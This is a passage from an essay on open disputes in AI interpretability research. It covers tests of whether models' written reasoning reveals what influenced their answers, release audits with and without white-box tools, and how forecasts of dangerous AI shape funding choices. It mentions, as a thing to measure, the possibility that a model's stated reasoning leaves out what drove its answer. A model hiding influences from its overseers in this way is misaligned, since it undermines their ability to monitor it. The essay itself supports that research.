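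Researchers can test several of the other disputed claims now. They can check whether written reasoning is becoming less informative by changing something that influences a model's answer, seeing whether the model mentions it, and repeating the test on each new version. They can test whether Cammarata's descriptions of neurons amount to an understanding of the model by checking whether people predict its behaviour on new prompts better with the descriptions than without them. They can also run release audits both with and without white-box tools. If the tools made no difference in many such audits, the case for prioritising interpretability on safety grounds would be much weaker.

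Other disagreements are about what the research is for, and would remain even if everyone accepted the results. Potts values interpretability partly for what it could contribute to linguistics and cognitive science, and wants the field to depend less on AI safety. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its advice about choosing goals is less relevant to people who want scientific understanding for its own sake, although it thinks they should test their insights too.

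Time and risk involve both kinds of disagreement. How soon dangerous AI will arrive is a question of fact. Google DeepMind thinks it might arrive within two to five years, so it gives extra weight to work that would be useful by then. But two funders who agree on the forecast and on Christiano's figure of 5% to 10% could still choose differently. One might prefer several small improvements that will almost certainly help, while the other might prefer a single project that will probably fail but could solve most of the problem.
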